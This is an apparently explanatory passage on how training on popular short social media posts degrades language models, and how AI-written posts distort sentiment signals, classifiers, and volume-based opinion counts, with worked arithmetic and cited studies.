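Most of the wrong answers to science questions came from models that skipped their reasoning. When the test didn't ask for written reasoning, the junk model scored only 4.6 points below the control model, so part of what it learned from short posts was probably to answer briefly. Even after training on ten times as many instruction examples, the junk model was still 17 points below its original level on the science questions.

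The control posts also did harm, especially on the personality test, so some of the decline came from training on X posts of any kind. The two sets differ in length as well as popularity, but popularity alone still lowered the score on the science questions by 16.6 points. The model did almost as well with 20% junk as with none. When Xing and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini to identify junk by its content, the harm was smaller, and on the science questions it disappeared once a fifth of the posts came from the control set.

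The experiment also differs greatly from how companies train large models. The largest of the four models had eight billion parameters, and all four were trained on the posts in a single concentrated stage at the end, whereas Llama 3's original training data had 15 trillion tokens. The posts date from 2021–2023, when people still wrote most of them, so the experiment tests the effect of popularity, not of AI writing.

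A developer who selects popular posts may also collect slightly more AI text, because AI writing attracts reactions. Wu and colleagues scored posts from 0 to 1 for AI use and found that a post scoring 0.1 higher than the same author's others got 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because such posts were longer and had fewer links. The additional AI posts would therefore tend to be longer, unlike the very short posts that caused the harm in Xing and colleagues' experiment.

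### What a sentiment model learns from a mixture

Suppose 60% of the posts that people write about a product are favourable. Models write a share *m* of all posts. They reproduce the favourable share they found in the previous round, plus five percentage points because their style is more cheerful. Then

next favourable share = (1 − *m*) × 60 + *m* × (present share + 5).

The gain is *m*, the models' share of the posts. If people's opinions don't change, the signal settles at 61.6% when models write 24% of the posts, 65% when they write half, and 80% when they write 80%. The loop would be weak at the AI share that Visokay and colleagues measured for the whole web, but it could be strong on a subject that few people write about. It would also be stronger if people adopted the opinions they read.

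Evidence that language models write more positively than people is mixed. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that new websites with AI text had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other new sites. AI text appeared on 35% of new websites by mid-2025. At that share, the average for all new sites would be 0.47, more than a third higher than for sites without AI text. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written Reddit comments expressed more appreciation. On LinkedIn, however, Wu and colleagues found that an author's posts were very slightly less positive when they used more AI. The difference between websites may therefore partly reflect who uses AI, such as companies advertising their products, and a developer can't correct for AI text by subtracting a fixed amount from sentiment scores.

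What a classifier learns from posts written by language models depends on its labels. If people label each post by what it says, the classifier can score every post accurately, but the average score no longer describes what people think. If the labels come from price moves, as in *FinMarBa*, the classifier learns that praise predicts little, because language models write praise whether or not anyone is enthusiastic. It may then give too little weight to praise from people who mean it.

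Model-written posts also resemble one another. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays written entirely by AI varied 63.6% less in meaning than essays people wrote without it. The formula for traders who share a model's errors also applies here. If the opinions in 1,000 posts have an average correlation of 0.1, the posts provide only about as much information about the average opinion as ten independent posts.

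### Why volume no longer counts people

The number of posts was a rough measure of how many people held a view, because some people post more than others. It worked partly because writing took effort, which limited how many posts one person could write. Suppose 900 people each write a post against a price rise, and ten supporters each use a model to write 200 posts. Favourable posts outnumber unfavourable ones by 2,000 to 900, although about 99% of the writers oppose the rise.

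Platforms block much of this automated commenting. LinkedIn stopped billions of automated comment attempts within a few months, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many comments got through or how many people were behind the attempts. As on Moltbook, counting each account once would limit the effect of mass commenting, but one person can open many accounts.

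Ordinary AI users may also post more. Wu and colleagues followed 44,936 LinkedIn authors over time. Those whose AI use clearly rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors whose AI use fell also posted 4.5% more, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

Removing AI-written posts creates a different error. If models write 2% of posts and a detector catches them all but also flags 1.7% of human posts, 45% of the posts it removes were written by people. Even a perfect detector would remove real opinions, because some people use models to polish their own complaints. Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, among authors with at least two posts and a country listed on their profile. A filter would therefore probably give people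 in the first three countries less weight. A pollster who asks a random sample of customers avoids both problems, because each person counts once regardless of how many posts they publish or how they write them.
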